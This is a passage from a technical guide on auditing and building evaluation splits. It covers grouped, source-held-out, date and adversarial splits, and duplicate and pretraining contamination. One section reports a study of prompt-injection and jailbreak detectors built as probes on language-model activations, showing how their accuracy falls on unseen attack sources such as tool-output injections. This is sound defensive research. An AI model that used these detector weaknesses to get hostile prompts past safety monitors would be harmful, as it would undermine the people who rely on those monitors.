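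Liu and Dorr also checked whether the four models ranked in the same order on the evaluation data and on the new sample. With unusual new words, the rankings matched in 78.7% of cases for random splits and 75.8% for adversarial splits. With random new words, they matched in 91.5% and 90.3% of cases. Random splits had only a small advantage, and much of the ranking was easy to get right because the strongest model led by a wide margin. All the new words came from the original datasets, since no separate data existed for these languages. Liu and Dorr decline to extend their conclusion to other tasks.

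### Malicious prompts from unseen datasets

The source changes much more in Fomin's tests of malicious-prompt detectors on his 18 datasets. His detectors are also probes, linear classifiers that use a language model's activations at the end of the user's message.

Fomin scores the detectors by *AUC*, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC stands for "area under the curve", and the curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless prompts blocked as the threshold varies, so computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

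With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation, where prompts from every dataset appear in both the training and test folds. It fell to 0.912 in leave-one-source-out evaluation, where each dataset was held out of training in turn. When a harmful prompt was paired with a harmless one, the harmless one got the higher score 8.8% of the time, up from 0.4%. The official test sets that come with six of the datasets did not reveal this drop. The AUC on them was 0.997, because their prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts.

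| Language model behind the detector | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-source-out | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B (Google) | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B (Alibaba) | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B (Alibaba) | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

(The printed scores for the smallest model imply a gap of 16.9 points instead of 16.5.)

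The difference can determine whether a detector is usable in practice. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama-based detector wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails in the official Enron test set. When it was trained without any Enron emails, it wrongly flagged 17.4%.

Fomin's classifier for recognising the source dataset reached its 96.6% accuracy (guessing would give 5.6%) on a transformed version of the activations. On the raw activations, which produced the AUC of 0.912, its accuracy was 89.1%. Neither figure measures how much a detector relies on information about the source. When Fomin removed 14 features he had identified as shortcuts, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, and he does not claim that these features cause the gap.

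He also tried seven remedies:

- training the detector against a second classifier that learns to recognise the dataset
- removing from the activations the 16 directions that best identify the dataset
- weighting examples by the inverse of their dataset's size
- weighting them by the inverse square root of that size
- weighting them to balance the categories of attack
- balancing the two classes
- setting shortcut features to zero, which he tried on Gemma only

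The methods changed the overall result for unseen datasets by between -1.75 and +0.7 points. Fomin tuned them only moderately, so better versions may exist. Removing the 16 directions did the most harm, although it raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset of attacks hidden in emails. Accuracy fell by 34 points on InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. This suggests that information about the source overlaps with information about the attack, which would make it hard to remove one without damaging the other.

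### Checking the result on prompts

Single-class datasets account for only part of the gap, since an average gap of 12.5 points remains on the five datasets with a reasonable mix of both classes. Their individual gaps range from 3.4 to 22.2 points. Including a sixth mixed dataset, which is 95% malicious, would raise the average to 41.1 points, so one large dataset can change the average substantially. Fomin concludes that the headline gap of 8.4 points understates the problem, but that comparison is doubtful because the gaps for mixed datasets appear to be in accuracy, while the headline gap is in AUC.

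Leaving out a dataset can also remove most examples of a particular kind of attack. The detector may then fail because it was trained on few similar examples, even if it has learned no shortcut. Fomin had two datasets of plainly harmful requests. When he left out one at a time, the detector caught 71.1% of those requests. When he left out both, it caught 44.6%. A leave-one-source-out score therefore depends on whether similar examples remain in the training data.

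For individual datasets, the ordinary accuracy was measured on the official test set and the leave-one-source-out accuracy on prompts from the main collection. The official test set for the deepset dataset has only 116 prompts, which gives a standard error of almost four points, so its gap of 2.5 points could easily be chance. For the jayavibhav dataset, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test set and 69.1% on prompts from the main collection, with 10,000 prompts in each. The official test set would have to be extraordinarily easy for the difference in prompts to explain that gap.

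Pooling can also lower the AUC in leave-one-source-out evaluation, where a different detector scores each dataset and Fomin combines all the scores into one ranking. Suppose one detector gives malicious prompts 0.9 and harmless ones 0.6, while another gives them 0.4 and 0.1. Each ranks its own dataset perfectly, but in the combined ranking the first detector's harmless prompts come above the second's malicious ones. If all four groups of prompts are the same size, a quarter of the malicious-harmless pairs are in the wrong order and the AUC is 0.75. This hardly matters in cross-validation, because all the detectors train on nearly the same mixture and their scores are on much the same scale.

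Part of the 8.4 points could therefore be an artefact of pooling. Fomin had little choice but to pool, since a dataset with only one class has no AUC of its own. For the six mixed datasets he reports separate values, from 0.994 down to 0.655, so the ranking is poor on some unseen datasets even without pooling. His audit also found that 10.5% of prompts, all harmless, have exact duplicates in other datasets. A dataset left out of training is therefore not always entirely unseen, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. The evidence for a substantial gap is strong, but the gap's exact size depends on the collection and the scoring method.

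### Reviews from other websites

In *Distributionally Robust Classifiers in Sentiment Analysis*, Li, Li and Zhang (2021) trained a classifier on IMDB film reviews and tested it on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. Accuracy fell from 83.6% on IMDB to 73.6% on Rotten Tomatoes. This was a small student project with single runs, and its other results suggest that a ten-point drop is not typical. A simpler classifier, also trained on IMDB, scored 77.7% on the same Rotten Tomatoes sentences. Twenty variants of the main classifier, trained with a method meant to protect against distribution shift, lost between 2.6 and 7.8 points. The two sources also differ in format, since an IMDB review can run to several paragraphs while each Rotten Tomatoes example is a single sentence.

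Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made a broader comparison in *GLUE-X*. They trained models on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, and added 15 test sets from other sources. For sentiment analysis, for instance, the models trained on short film-review passages from SST2 and were tested on longer reviews from IMDB and reviews from Yelp, Amazon and the Indian retailer Flipkart. Across all tasks, scores averaged 20% lower on the new sources. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6.

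Yang and colleagues also gave the new test sets to people, who first saw a few examples from the original data. These people scored 81.3, about seven points more than the best model. If human performance is a fair guide to what is possible, a little under half of ELECTRA-large's 14.6-point drop was avoidable, and the rest reflects harder texts or less consistent labels. The average also includes some test data designed to be difficult, such as HANS, a set of sentence pairs written to make a common shortcut fail.

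A study of named-entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations, allows a similar separation. Vajjala and Balasubramaniam (2022), in *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?*, tested three widely used systems on a collection that mixes several kinds of text. On random splits, the systems averaged F1 scores between 88 and 91. When one of them, Stanza, was trained only on news, it scored 89 on news and 67 on telephone conversations. A version trained on every kind of text scored 77 on the conversations. Adding conversations to the training data, along with more text overall, therefore removed about ten points of the 22-point difference. The other twelve remained, probably largely because transcribed speech is harder to process.

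### Whether stronger models have narrowed the gap

The gap is smaller for stronger models but has not disappeared, although none of these studies covers the largest models of 2026. In GLUE-X, ELECTRA-large lost 16% of its score on new sources, compared with the average of 20%, and small models such as DistilBERT had some of the lowest scores. But larger models did not always do better, since ELECTRA-large outperformed T5-large on new sources with less than half as many parameters.

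A bigger change came when developers began to prompt large language models instead of training a small model on one source. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan et al., 2023) compared the two approaches on BOSS, a benchmark of five tasks that include sentiment classification and toxic comment detection. According to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), each task has one large dataset for training and three from other sources for testing. The sentiment models train on Amazon reviews, and one of their test sets, DynaSent, contains examples designed to mislead existing classifiers.

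Yuan and colleagues found that the small trained models did significantly better on data from the training source, while large models given only a few examples in the prompt did better on other sources, though both kinds still had difficulty. This may be because a prompted model has not adjusted its parameters to one website's films, authors and labelling habits. It relies on fewer shortcuts that fail on a new source, but it also misses the benefit of that training on familiar text. Part of the prompted models' smaller drop in score may therefore come from a lower score on the familiar source.

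The overstatement also occurs when a developer trains a classifier on top of a large model, as Fomin did. The gap was over 15 points for his two small Qwen models and about 8 for the larger Llama and Gemma models. Increasing the size further brought no clear improvement on unseen datasets, where a detector built on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.910, against 0.912 for the one with 8 billion. Fomin did not run cross-validation for the 70-billion-parameter model, so its gap is unknown. Results on individual datasets were mixed. With activations from each model's final layer, the larger model's detector caught 52% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, compared with 43% for the smaller one, but only 65% on InjecAgent, compared with 99%.

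Fomin also prompted Llama-3.1-8B to judge prompts directly. This avoids training on any of the datasets, but the result depends on the wording of the instruction. Across four instructions, the model caught between 11% and 93% of the attacks hidden in emails, documents and tool output. With the instruction that gave the highest detection rate, it also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts.

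## Auditing a split you already have

An audit looks for links between evaluation texts and training texts, then measures how much each link changes the score. It starts with easy steps, such as counting shared identifiers, before any that require training extra models or labelling new text. Counting overlaps with the test set does no harm, but repeatedly scoring models on it would make its scores a less reliable estimate of performance on new data. Steps that involve scoring should therefore use development data where possible.

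### Shared identifiers

The developer lists the film, author, annotator, source and date of every text and counts how many of these occur on both sides of the split. For films, the developer should also count the reviews of the shared films. Suppose a development set has 1,000 reviews of 100 films, and ten of those films also occur in training. If the ten are popular films with 40 reviews each, 10% of the films overlap but 40% of the reviews do. The share of reviews is the r in the earlier formula for how much shared films raise a development score.

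Often an identifier is missing. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), which audits an archive of time-series datasets, handles this by marking each split as leaking, clean or unknown. A split counts as leaking if the data or documentation establish that one subject, device or recording session contributed to both sides. It counts as clean only if they document the absence of sharing, or if each item is a separate event with no known grouping above it. The same marks can describe IMDB:

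| Identifier | Training half and test half | Random development set and remaining training reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Film | Clean | Leaking |
| Author | Unknown | Unknown, but sharing is very likely |
| Website | Shared | Shared |
| Date | Unknown | Same mix of dates |

A developer who cannot rule out shared authors across the split should assume that they may have raised the score. Shared websites and dates matter only if the classifier will have to work on other websites or in later years.

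Tabulating labels by identifier also helps. If one reviewer wrote 200 reviews and 190 are negative, a model that recognises his style can get 95% of them right by always predicting negative. Recognising him would barely help it predict the label if his reviews were evenly divided.

Splits that share no identifiers may still share films or reviewers, because identifiers can be wrong. One film may be listed under both its English and French titles, and one reviewer may have two accounts. The next step is therefore to compare the texts.

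### Duplicate and near-duplicate texts

To find exact copies, the developer removes differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation, computes a *hash* of each text (a short fingerprint that is the same for identical texts), and looks for matching hashes across the split. For social-media posts, *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication* (2024) first replaces user names and links with fixed tokens, so that posts that differ only in those count as the same. Copies with conflicting labels are also worth looking for, as *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* does, because at least one of the labels is probably wrong.

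Finding near-copies requires a measure of similarity. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words, and two texts that share many long n-grams probably have a common origin. "A slow start but a superb final hour" contains six three-word runs. "Slow start, but a superb final hour" contains five, all of which occur in the first sentence. "It drags at first, yet the last sixty minutes are magnificent" expresses much the same opinion but shares none of them.

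Elangovan and colleagues used counts of single words to calculate the similarity scores reported earlier, then repeated the calculation with two- and three-word sequences. They measured cosine similarity on a scale where 100 means two texts contain the same words or sequences in the same proportions and 0 means they share none. The table gives the average similarity between each test text and its closest training text.

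| Dataset and task | Single words | Two-word runs | Three-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMed, protein interactions, random split | 97.0 | 82.3 | 73.2 |
| AIMed, documents kept whole | 67.1 | 36.1 | 20.8 |
| ChEMU, chemical names in patents | 68.5 | 42.4 | 31.6 |
| SST2, film-review sentiment | 46.1 | 17.4 | 1.4 |
| BC3ACT, classifying biomedical texts | 26.8 | 6.9 | 1.8 |

The columns are most informative together. SST2 scores 46.1 on single words but almost nothing on three-word runs, so its texts mostly share only vocabulary. On the random AIMed split, three-word runs still score 73.2, which suggests long stretches of identical text. Elangovan and colleagues give no general limit for acceptable similarity, because the limit depends on the task and the data. An average can hide a few exact copies, so a developer should sort the pairs by similarity and read the closest hundred.

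To find reworded copies, developers use *embeddings*. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and the developer again looks for high cosine similarity. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used this method to search 260 gigabytes of the data used to train the language model Olmo 3. They were looking for *semantic duplicates* of benchmark problems, which are texts so close in substance that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. A second language model judged the candidate pairs.

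Standard filters missed nearly all the confirmed duplicates. A search for shared 13-word runs removed 6.1% of the duplicates of problems from the programming site CodeForces and 0.1% of those from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No single filter removed more than 6.5%. Embeddings found far more, but only 60% to 85% of the sampled pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were true duplicates, so someone still has to check the matches.

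Two viewers may independently write that a film drags at first and ends well. Future reviewers will do the same, so having such a pair split between the training and development sets does not make the development score misleading. Similar texts are a bigger concern when one derives from the other, for instance when a developer has used a language model to paraphrase training examples or when one collection of malicious prompts contains attacks adapted from another.

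Shuffling the data again will not remove duplicates. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a dataset of documents in sixteen categories and reports that 35.2% of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in training. The figure for the validation set is 35.4%, so another random split would contain about as many. The rate varies by category, from 7% for emails to 58% for résumés and over 80% for specifications, so the overlap could raise the score in some categories and have little effect on others. A developer has to find the duplicates before deleting them or keeping each set of copies on one side of the split.

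### Whether the overlap raises the score

A large overlap can have a small effect. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to check translations of word problems into formal logic. From a problem and a candidate translation, the model estimates whether the candidate is logically equivalent to a reference translation it does not see. The benchmark has 950 rows, each with a problem and a candidate, and none of its problem identifiers occurs in the training data.

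Singh and colleagues compared the text of the problems and found that 298 rows, or 31.4%, repeated a training problem word for word. The repeats came from 34 problem statements that received new identifiers when the researchers constructed the data in two passes. In 44 rows, the candidate translation was also identical to one in training.

The AUC was 0.982 on the rows whose problems also appeared in training, 0.955 on the 652 rows with new problems, and 0.961 on the whole benchmark. Almost a third of the rows overlapped with training, but leaving them out lowered the AUC by only 0.006. On the AIMed dataset, by contrast, keeping documents whole when splitting the data lowered F1 by 13 to 14 points. A developer therefore has to measure how much the overlap changes the score, as well as how many rows overlap.

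Another experiment in the same paper may explain why the effect was so small. The benchmark contains several candidates for each problem, so recognising a problem helps only if its candidates tend to have the same label. When Singh and colleagues gave the model the problem without the translation, its AUC was 0.521, close to guessing. An earlier version of the model reached 0.751 on the problem alone. The same overlap might have mattered more for that version, so a developer who changes the model should repeat the measurement.

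Singh and colleagues removed overlapping rows from the evaluation data. Elangovan and colleagues instead grouped test texts by similarity to the training data and compared scores between groups. On SST2, accuracy was 85.0% in the least similar group and 96.8% in the most similar. This difference disappeared when they made the groups equal in size, so it is not strong evidence of memorisation. The original least similar group held only 1.1% of the test texts, and its reported scores are consistent with three errors in 20 texts.

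Groups can differ in class balance as well as similarity. On BC3ACT, F1 rose from 56.4 to 63.0 as similarity increased, while accuracy fell from 85.8% to 77.5%. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that class balance caused the fall in accuracy. Half of the training texts are positive but only 17% of the test texts are, and the positive test texts are more like the training data than the negative ones.

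A more direct method is to remove the copies from the training data and train again. *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication* compares models trained on the original data, on the data without exact copies of test posts, and on the data without near-copies. The test posts stay the same, so differences in their difficulty cannot affect the comparison. To account for the smaller training set, the developer can train one more model after removing the same number of posts at random.

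Retraining also reveals an effect that comparing rows can miss. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on those problems and by about as much on the other half, so comparing the two halves would have suggested that the copies had no effect. Training on similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed the score, so a shared topic does not explain the gain. Likewise, the model that scored 0.955 in the logic benchmark had trained on the repeated problems, and a model trained without them might score lower on the new problems too.

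### Telling the two sets apart

The sets can still differ in ways that no list of identifiers covers. A developer can look for such differences by training a classifier to recognise which set a text comes from. The procedure ignores the task labels:

1. Take equal numbers of training and development texts and label each with its set.
2. Train a simple classifier, such as one based on word counts, on half of these texts.
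3. Measure its accuracy on the other half.

If the accuracy is about 50%, this classifier has detected no useful difference. With 10,000 texts in the second half, the standard error is half a percentage point, so 53% would indicate a real but small difference. To compare several sources, the developer trains the classifier to predict each text's source and compares its accuracy with that of always predicting the largest source. For example, Fomin's classifier for prompt datasets was right 96.6% of the time.

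If the training and development sets contain different films, a classifier that has seen one review of *Jaws* from the development set can use the title to assign every other review of *Jaws* to that set. High accuracy would then only confirm that the films differ, which the developer already knew. Putting all reviews of a film in the same half avoids this.

High accuracy at telling the two sets apart does not prove that the sentiment classifier will fail. In the earlier example, the line "Posted from our app" separates the two websites perfectly but does no harm to a classifier that does not use it. A developer should find the words that separate the sets and check whether they also predict the label in training. If they do, the sentiment classifier may have learned to use them. In the example, deleting the line from the development reviews and scoring them again would show whether it has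 any effect.

With several sources, there is also a way to find features whose weight depends on one of them. Fomin calls it *retention*. Let wⱼ be the coefficient of feature j in a linear classifier trained on all sources, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its coefficient when source i is left out. Then

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

A value near 1 means the coefficient barely shrinks whichever source is left out, and a negative value means the association reverses when some source is left out. Suppose "popcorn" has a coefficient of −0.8, which shrinks to −0.1 when one website is left out. Its retention is at most 0.125, so most of the association between "popcorn" and bad reviews came from that website. Fomin classed between 28% and 44% of the most important features in his detectors as shortcuts, depending on the language model. But low retention does not measure how much a feature harms a classifier, since removing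 14 such features hardly changed his results.

A task model can still make more errors on shifted data even when a classifier has low accuracy in telling the sets apart. Søgaard and colleagues found *Wall Street Journal* and Xinhua articles only slightly easier to separate than two sections of the *Journal*. Yet their part-of-speech tagger's error, as a percentage of a random guesser's error, rose from 3.8% on random splits to 7.3% on Xinhua. Part of that rise may come from a change of annotators, which a classifier given only the texts cannot detect.

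### Comparing errors step by step

To find out how much the differences hurt the task model's performance, the developer has to compare its errors on several kinds of data. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022), a practical guide to machine-learning projects, recommends setting aside part of the training data as a "training dev set". This set comes from the same distribution as the training data, but the model does not train on it. The ordinary development set comes from the distribution the developer cares about.

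Ng's example is a program that detects cats in pictures, a task on which people make almost no errors. If the error is 1% on the training set, 5% on the training dev set and 5% on the development set, the model has overfitted the training set. If the three figures are 1%, 1.5% and 10%, the model does well on new pictures like those it was trained on but poorly on the development set, a problem Ng calls *data mismatch*. If they are 10%, 11% and 20%, there is a mismatch and the model also does badly on its training data.

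An audit of film reviews needs one more set, because new films and new websites are different kinds of change. The developer trains one model and measures its error on four sets of reviews. The figures here are invented.

| Reviews | Error | Increase | Likely reason for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reviews | 3% | – | – |
| Held-out reviews of films in the training data | 9% | 6 points | The model has fitted individual reviews too closely |
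| Reviews of new films on the same website | 14% | 5 points | It relies on knowledge of particular films |
| Reviews of new films on another website | 22% | 8 points | The source has changed |

A developer with only a random split would see the 9% and might add more reviews of the same films, which could lower that figure without helping on new films. The other website's reviews should also be about films absent from training. Otherwise, what the model learned about those films in training would make the last step look too small.

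Each reason in the table is a hypothesis. The new films might just have harder reviews, which a variant of the experiment by Geva and colleagues on annotators can test. The developer moves half of the new films' reviews into the training data, removes the same number of other reviews from it, trains again and compares the two models on the remaining half. If the error on that half falls from 14% to 10%, having reviews of the same films in the training data accounts for about four of the five points. The remaining point is probably due to a difference in difficulty.

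For the last step, Ng suggests measuring two more error rates. One is people's error rate on each kind of data. If people disagree with the labels on 2% of reviews from the first website and 4% from the second, about two of the eight points may come from harder reviews or less consistent labels. The other is the classifier's error rate after some data from the new source is added to the training set. Ng measures this on the added examples, but separate reviews from that website give a better estimate of the error on future reviews. If the error on the separate reviews falls from 22% to 17%, suitable training data can remove five of the eight points.

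Reading the errors helps to identify what differs. Ng describes a speech recogniser that does poorly on its development set because most of the recordings were made in cars, while most training recordings have a quiet background. He recommends going through about 100 examples by hand to find such a pattern. For reviews from a new website, the developer might find that half the errors are on one-line comments, or that the site's users call a film "fine" when they dislike it.

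### What the language model has already read

Everything so far concerns the developer's own training data, but many classifiers start from a language model that has already learned from a vast collection of text (*pretraining*). IMDB's test reviews have been public since 2011, so they may be in the pretraining data, possibly with their star ratings. Even if they are not, the model may have learned which films people disliked from other reviews of the same films. A grouped split cannot prevent this, because pretraining happens before the developer divides the data. As with shared films, this is a problem only if the classifier will have to handle new releases.

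If the training data are public, the developer can search them for the evaluation texts. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data used for a late stage of Olmo 3's training. The Olmo team had screened its data for such overlaps, and has since corrected the error. Semantic duplicates were rare in the data as a whole, at an estimated four texts in 10,000. Yet when the researchers trained three models on data with duplicates at that rate, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR reasoning problems that had no duplicates in the data. The effect on sentiment classification could be quite different.

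Most developers cannot search a model's training data, so they have to infer what it contains from the model's behaviour. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert tested three methods for doing this on 25 models. Of 335 results they could check, 201 (60%) were correct.

*LLM Dataset Inference* combines several measures of how predictable a text is to the model, then applies a statistical test to the difference between the suspect texts and reference texts that the model was certainly not trained on. When the reference texts came from the same collection as the suspect texts, the method was right in 28 of 32 cases. But it also wrongly indicated that all three sizes of the model OLMo 2 had been trained on the training portions of MMLU and DROP, two question-answering benchmarks. Zarzecki and colleagues suspect that the method had detected differences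 in style or difficulty between those portions and the test portions, which served as the reference.

*Post-Hoc Dataset Inference* generates artificial texts, so it doesn't need real ones that the audited model has never seen. When the generator had 2,000 texts to learn from, about the size of a benchmark, a classifier could usually tell the artificial texts from real ones without any information from the audited model. The method was right in 12 of 32 cases, and in 23 of 32 when the generator had nearly a whole collection to learn from. *CoDeC* measures how often showing the model another text from the same dataset makes it less confident, which suggests that it was trained on the dataset. In a trial on 32 combinations of model and dataset, *CoDeC* reported training in every case, although half of the datasets were test portions that the models had never seen.

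These methods can suggest that something is wrong, but a negative result is no evidence that a test set is clean. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that documentation of the training data is still the most reliable basis for calling a test set clean. Without that documentation, an audit should list pretraining as "unknown".

A simpler experiment is to give the language model only a film's title and year and ask whether a review of it is likely to be positive. If its answers match the labels much more often than chance, the model has information about the films' reception that could raise the development score, though it may not use that information when it classifies a full review.

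*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, recommends that an audit record the time between a benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff. It also warns that a benchmark that is clean today may enter the next collection of web text. A developer who switches to a newer language model therefore has to check the dates again, even if the split has not changed.

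## Building a development set that resembles the data to come

If an audit shows that a development set has too much in common with the training data, the developer has to build another. How to build it depends on what, if anything, will be new when the model is in use. New films, authors, websites and years each require a different method.

### Deciding what will be new

A random split is right when the same groups will keep appearing once the classifier is in use, as Sharma and colleagues expected of questions on Quora. Their choice of split also affected which kind of model looked best. On the random split, their best neural network scored 83.4%, and their best tree-based model, which used only 25 hand-made features such as the number of words two questions share, scored 75.7%. On a split where no question appeared on both sides, the neural networks lost about 10% while the tree-based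 models did as well as before, which would eliminate the neural network's lead.

A developer can often measure how much will be new. Suppose a service looks through last month's reviews and finds that a share s of them concern films in its training data. The accuracy to expect is then

s · a_seen + (1 − s) · a_new

where a_seen and a_new are, as before, the model's accuracy on films in the training data and on new ones. In the earlier example, model A scored 90% on seen films and 84% on new ones, while model B scored 86% on both. A is the better choice if s is above one third, and B is better if s is below it. A developer who scores the two kinds of review separately can apply the weights that fit the service.

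| What will be new in use | Suitable development set | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Random split | Only the held-out texts |
| Films, authors or other groups | Grouped split | An identifier for every text |
| Websites or datasets | Held-out source, or leave-one-source-out | Several labelled sources |
| The period | Split by date | Dates, and doing without the newest texts in training |
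| A known property, such as length | Split by that property | Doing without the most extreme texts in training |
| Something the developer cannot name | Adversarial split | Distances between texts, and repeated training |
| Several of these at once | Newly collected text | Collection and labelling |

### Splitting by film, author or both

To make a grouped split by film, the developer shuffles the films rather than the individual reviews, then moves all the reviews of one film at a time into the development set until it reaches the planned size. The developer should then check that no film appears in both the training and development sets and that the two sets have similar shares of positive reviews.

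Yeshpanov (2026) followed this practice in *100,000+ Movie Reviews from Kazakhstan*, dividing 100,502 reviews of 4,943 films from the ticketing website kino.kz 80:10:10 by film. Because each film's reviews stay together, the split is only approximate, with 80,009, 10,829 and 9,664 reviews in the three parts. Small categories can deviate further from the intended proportions. Reviews that switch between languages, usually Kazakh and Russian, make up 1.0% of the training reviews but 1.8% of the development reviews. A developer who needs such a category in proportion can shuffle the films again, as long as they choose between shuffles using only these counts, never a model's score.

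A grouped split takes little work if the identifiers exist, but it makes the score less certain, because the score's precision depends more on the number of films than on the number of reviews. Grouping by film prevents only the leakage between reviews of the same film, so the same reviewers may still appear on both sides of the split in the Kazakhstan corpus. Splitting the corpus by author would be difficult, because kino.kz gives many anonymous reviewers the same generic name.

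Splitting by film and author together is harder even with complete identifiers. If Anna reviewed *Jaws* and *Alien*, and Ben reviewed *Alien* and *Heat*, all four reviews have to stay on one side. In a large collection, such chains soon tie most of the reviews into a single block. The way out is to assign films and authors separately. If 20% of the films and 20% of the authors go to the development side, and the two assignments are unrelated, 25,000 reviews divide roughly as follows:

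| | Training author | Development author |
|---|---|---|
| Training film | 16,000 (training data) | 4,000 |
| Development film | 4,000 | 1,000 |

The model trains on the 16,000 reviews in the first cell. The developer uses the 1,000 in the last cell to measure its accuracy when both film and author are new, and the other two cells to measure the effect of each separately. This keeps a large share of the reviews, 36%, out of training until the developer has made all the choices.

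### Holding out sources

A developer who expects data from new websites should hold out at least one source for development and another for the test. The result then depends on one source, which may be unusually easy or hard. Leave-one-source-out evaluation reduces this risk but requires one training run per source. The developer should hold out similar sources together, such as Fomin's two datasets of plainly harmful requests.

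If the developer uses the leave-one-source-out scores to choose settings, they become development scores, and no untouched source remains for a final estimate. With few sources, it may be too costly to lock one away from the start. The alternative is to nest the procedure:

1. Choose a source A for testing and put it aside.
2. Hold out each remaining source in turn, train on the rest (without A) and average the scores for each setting.
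3. Train with the best setting on everything except A, and test on A.
4. Repeat with every other source in the role of A.

With six sources, this takes 15 training runs per setting, because a model trained without A and B can be used whether A or B is the test source. Six final runs follow. With 18 sources, as in Fomin's collection, it takes 153 runs per setting, which is practical for a linear probe but rarely for a large network.

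Holding out sources cannot reveal a problem that all the sources share. The scanned documents in *RVL-CDIP* all come from an archive of lawsuits against American tobacco companies. According to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, 92% of the pages have identification codes. A classifier given only features of these codes, such as their position and first digits, put 69% of the documents in the right one of sixteen categories, while guessing would give about 6%. The codes will appear in both the training and development sets however a developer divides the archive.

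Testing on documents from an outside source can show that a model fails, but finding the reason takes further experiments. The audit's researchers collected 1,002 documents from a public repository and web searches. The accuracy of DiT, a model that classifies the page image, fell from 92.8% on the archive's test set to 71.2% on these documents. When the researchers erased the codes from the training pages and retrained the model, its accuracy on the outside documents was still only 71.4%, which suggests that the codes were not the main cause of the drop.

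### Splitting by date, length or another property

To split by date, the developer trains on texts up to a cutoff, develops on the period after it and tests on a still later period. Film reviews involve two dates, the film's release date and the date of the review, which can be years apart. In the Kazakhstan corpus, the earliest film with a review in Kazakh dates from 2002, but the first such review on the site dates from 2011. Splitting only by review date leaves old films in the development set, while splitting only by release date can put reviews written years after the cutoff into the training data. A service that labels reviews of new releases should use both dates, training on reviews written before the cutoff and developing on later reviews of films released after it.

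One cutoff measures only one change, which may have been unusually large or small. Søgaard and colleagues trained versions of an emoji predictor on tweets from single days within a two-month period and tested each version on the last day. Performance was significantly correlated with the length of the gap between the training and test days. Testing several cutoffs can similarly show a developer how quickly accuracy falls and help them decide how often to retrain.

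Splits by length work similarly. Søgaard and colleagues compared holding out the longest sentences with holding out sentences of randomly chosen lengths or those with the rarest words, for their two probes. The figures are again the share of a guesser's errors that the probe avoids.

| Held-out sentences | Word in sentence | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|
| Standard split | 0.520 | 0.800 |
| Randomly chosen lengths | 0.554 | 0.798 |
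| Rarest words | 0.339 | 0.731 |
| Longest sentences | 0.232 | 0.695 |

Holding out random lengths hardly lowered the scores, probably because the training data still contained both shorter and longer sentences. A test of how well a model handles unfamiliar lengths needs held-out texts that are all shorter or all longer than the training texts, depending on which way the lengths will shift. A developer whose classifier will move from long reviews to one-line comments should hold out the shortest reviews, since a good score on the longest would not show how well the classifier handles short texts.

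A split by length needs no identifiers and takes minutes to make. But it tests only the property that the developer thought of. Splitting IMDb reviews by length, for example, doesn't test how the classifier handles reviews from other sources.

### Adversarial splits

An adversarial split, which makes the two sides as different as possible, requires no guess about which property will change. Søgaard and colleagues measure the difference by the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the least work it takes to turn one distribution into another:

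W(P, Q) = min Σ γᵢⱼ · d(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here d(xᵢ, yⱼ) is the distance between a point of P and a point of Q, and γᵢⱼ is how much of P's weight moves from xᵢ to yⱼ. The minimum is over all ways of moving the weight that turn P exactly into Q. For example, if three training reviews have 100, 200 and 300 words and three development reviews have 150, 250 and 350, each third of the weight moves 50 words, so the distance is 50. If the development reviews had 400, 500 and 600 words, the distance would be 300.

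Finding the division with the largest distance is infeasible for a real dataset, because the number of possible divisions is astronomical and the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known. Søgaard and colleagues therefore use an approximation:

1. Compute distances between the texts and store them in a *ball tree*, a structure that makes it quick to find a text's nearest neighbours.
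2. Pick a point at random as the centre.
3. Hold out its k nearest neighbours, where k is the planned size of the held-out set.
4. Train on the remaining texts and score the model on the held-out ones.
5. Repeat with other centres and average the scores. Søgaard and colleagues averaged five runs.

The held-out texts form a cluster, perhaps reviews of horror films or very short reviews. Near-copies mostly end up on the same side of the split, but a pair at the edge of the cluster can still be separated, as can two reviews of one film. A developer can avoid this by removing duplicates first and clustering whole films instead of single reviews.

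An adversarial split removes a whole region of the data from training, which can produce a worse model, as it did in Liu and Dorr's experiments. The shift it creates may have little to do with the one that will occur in use, so the score can still be too favourable. Adversarial splits are perhaps most useful for finding weak spots, by reading the examples in the cluster on which the model does worst.

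### Collecting new text

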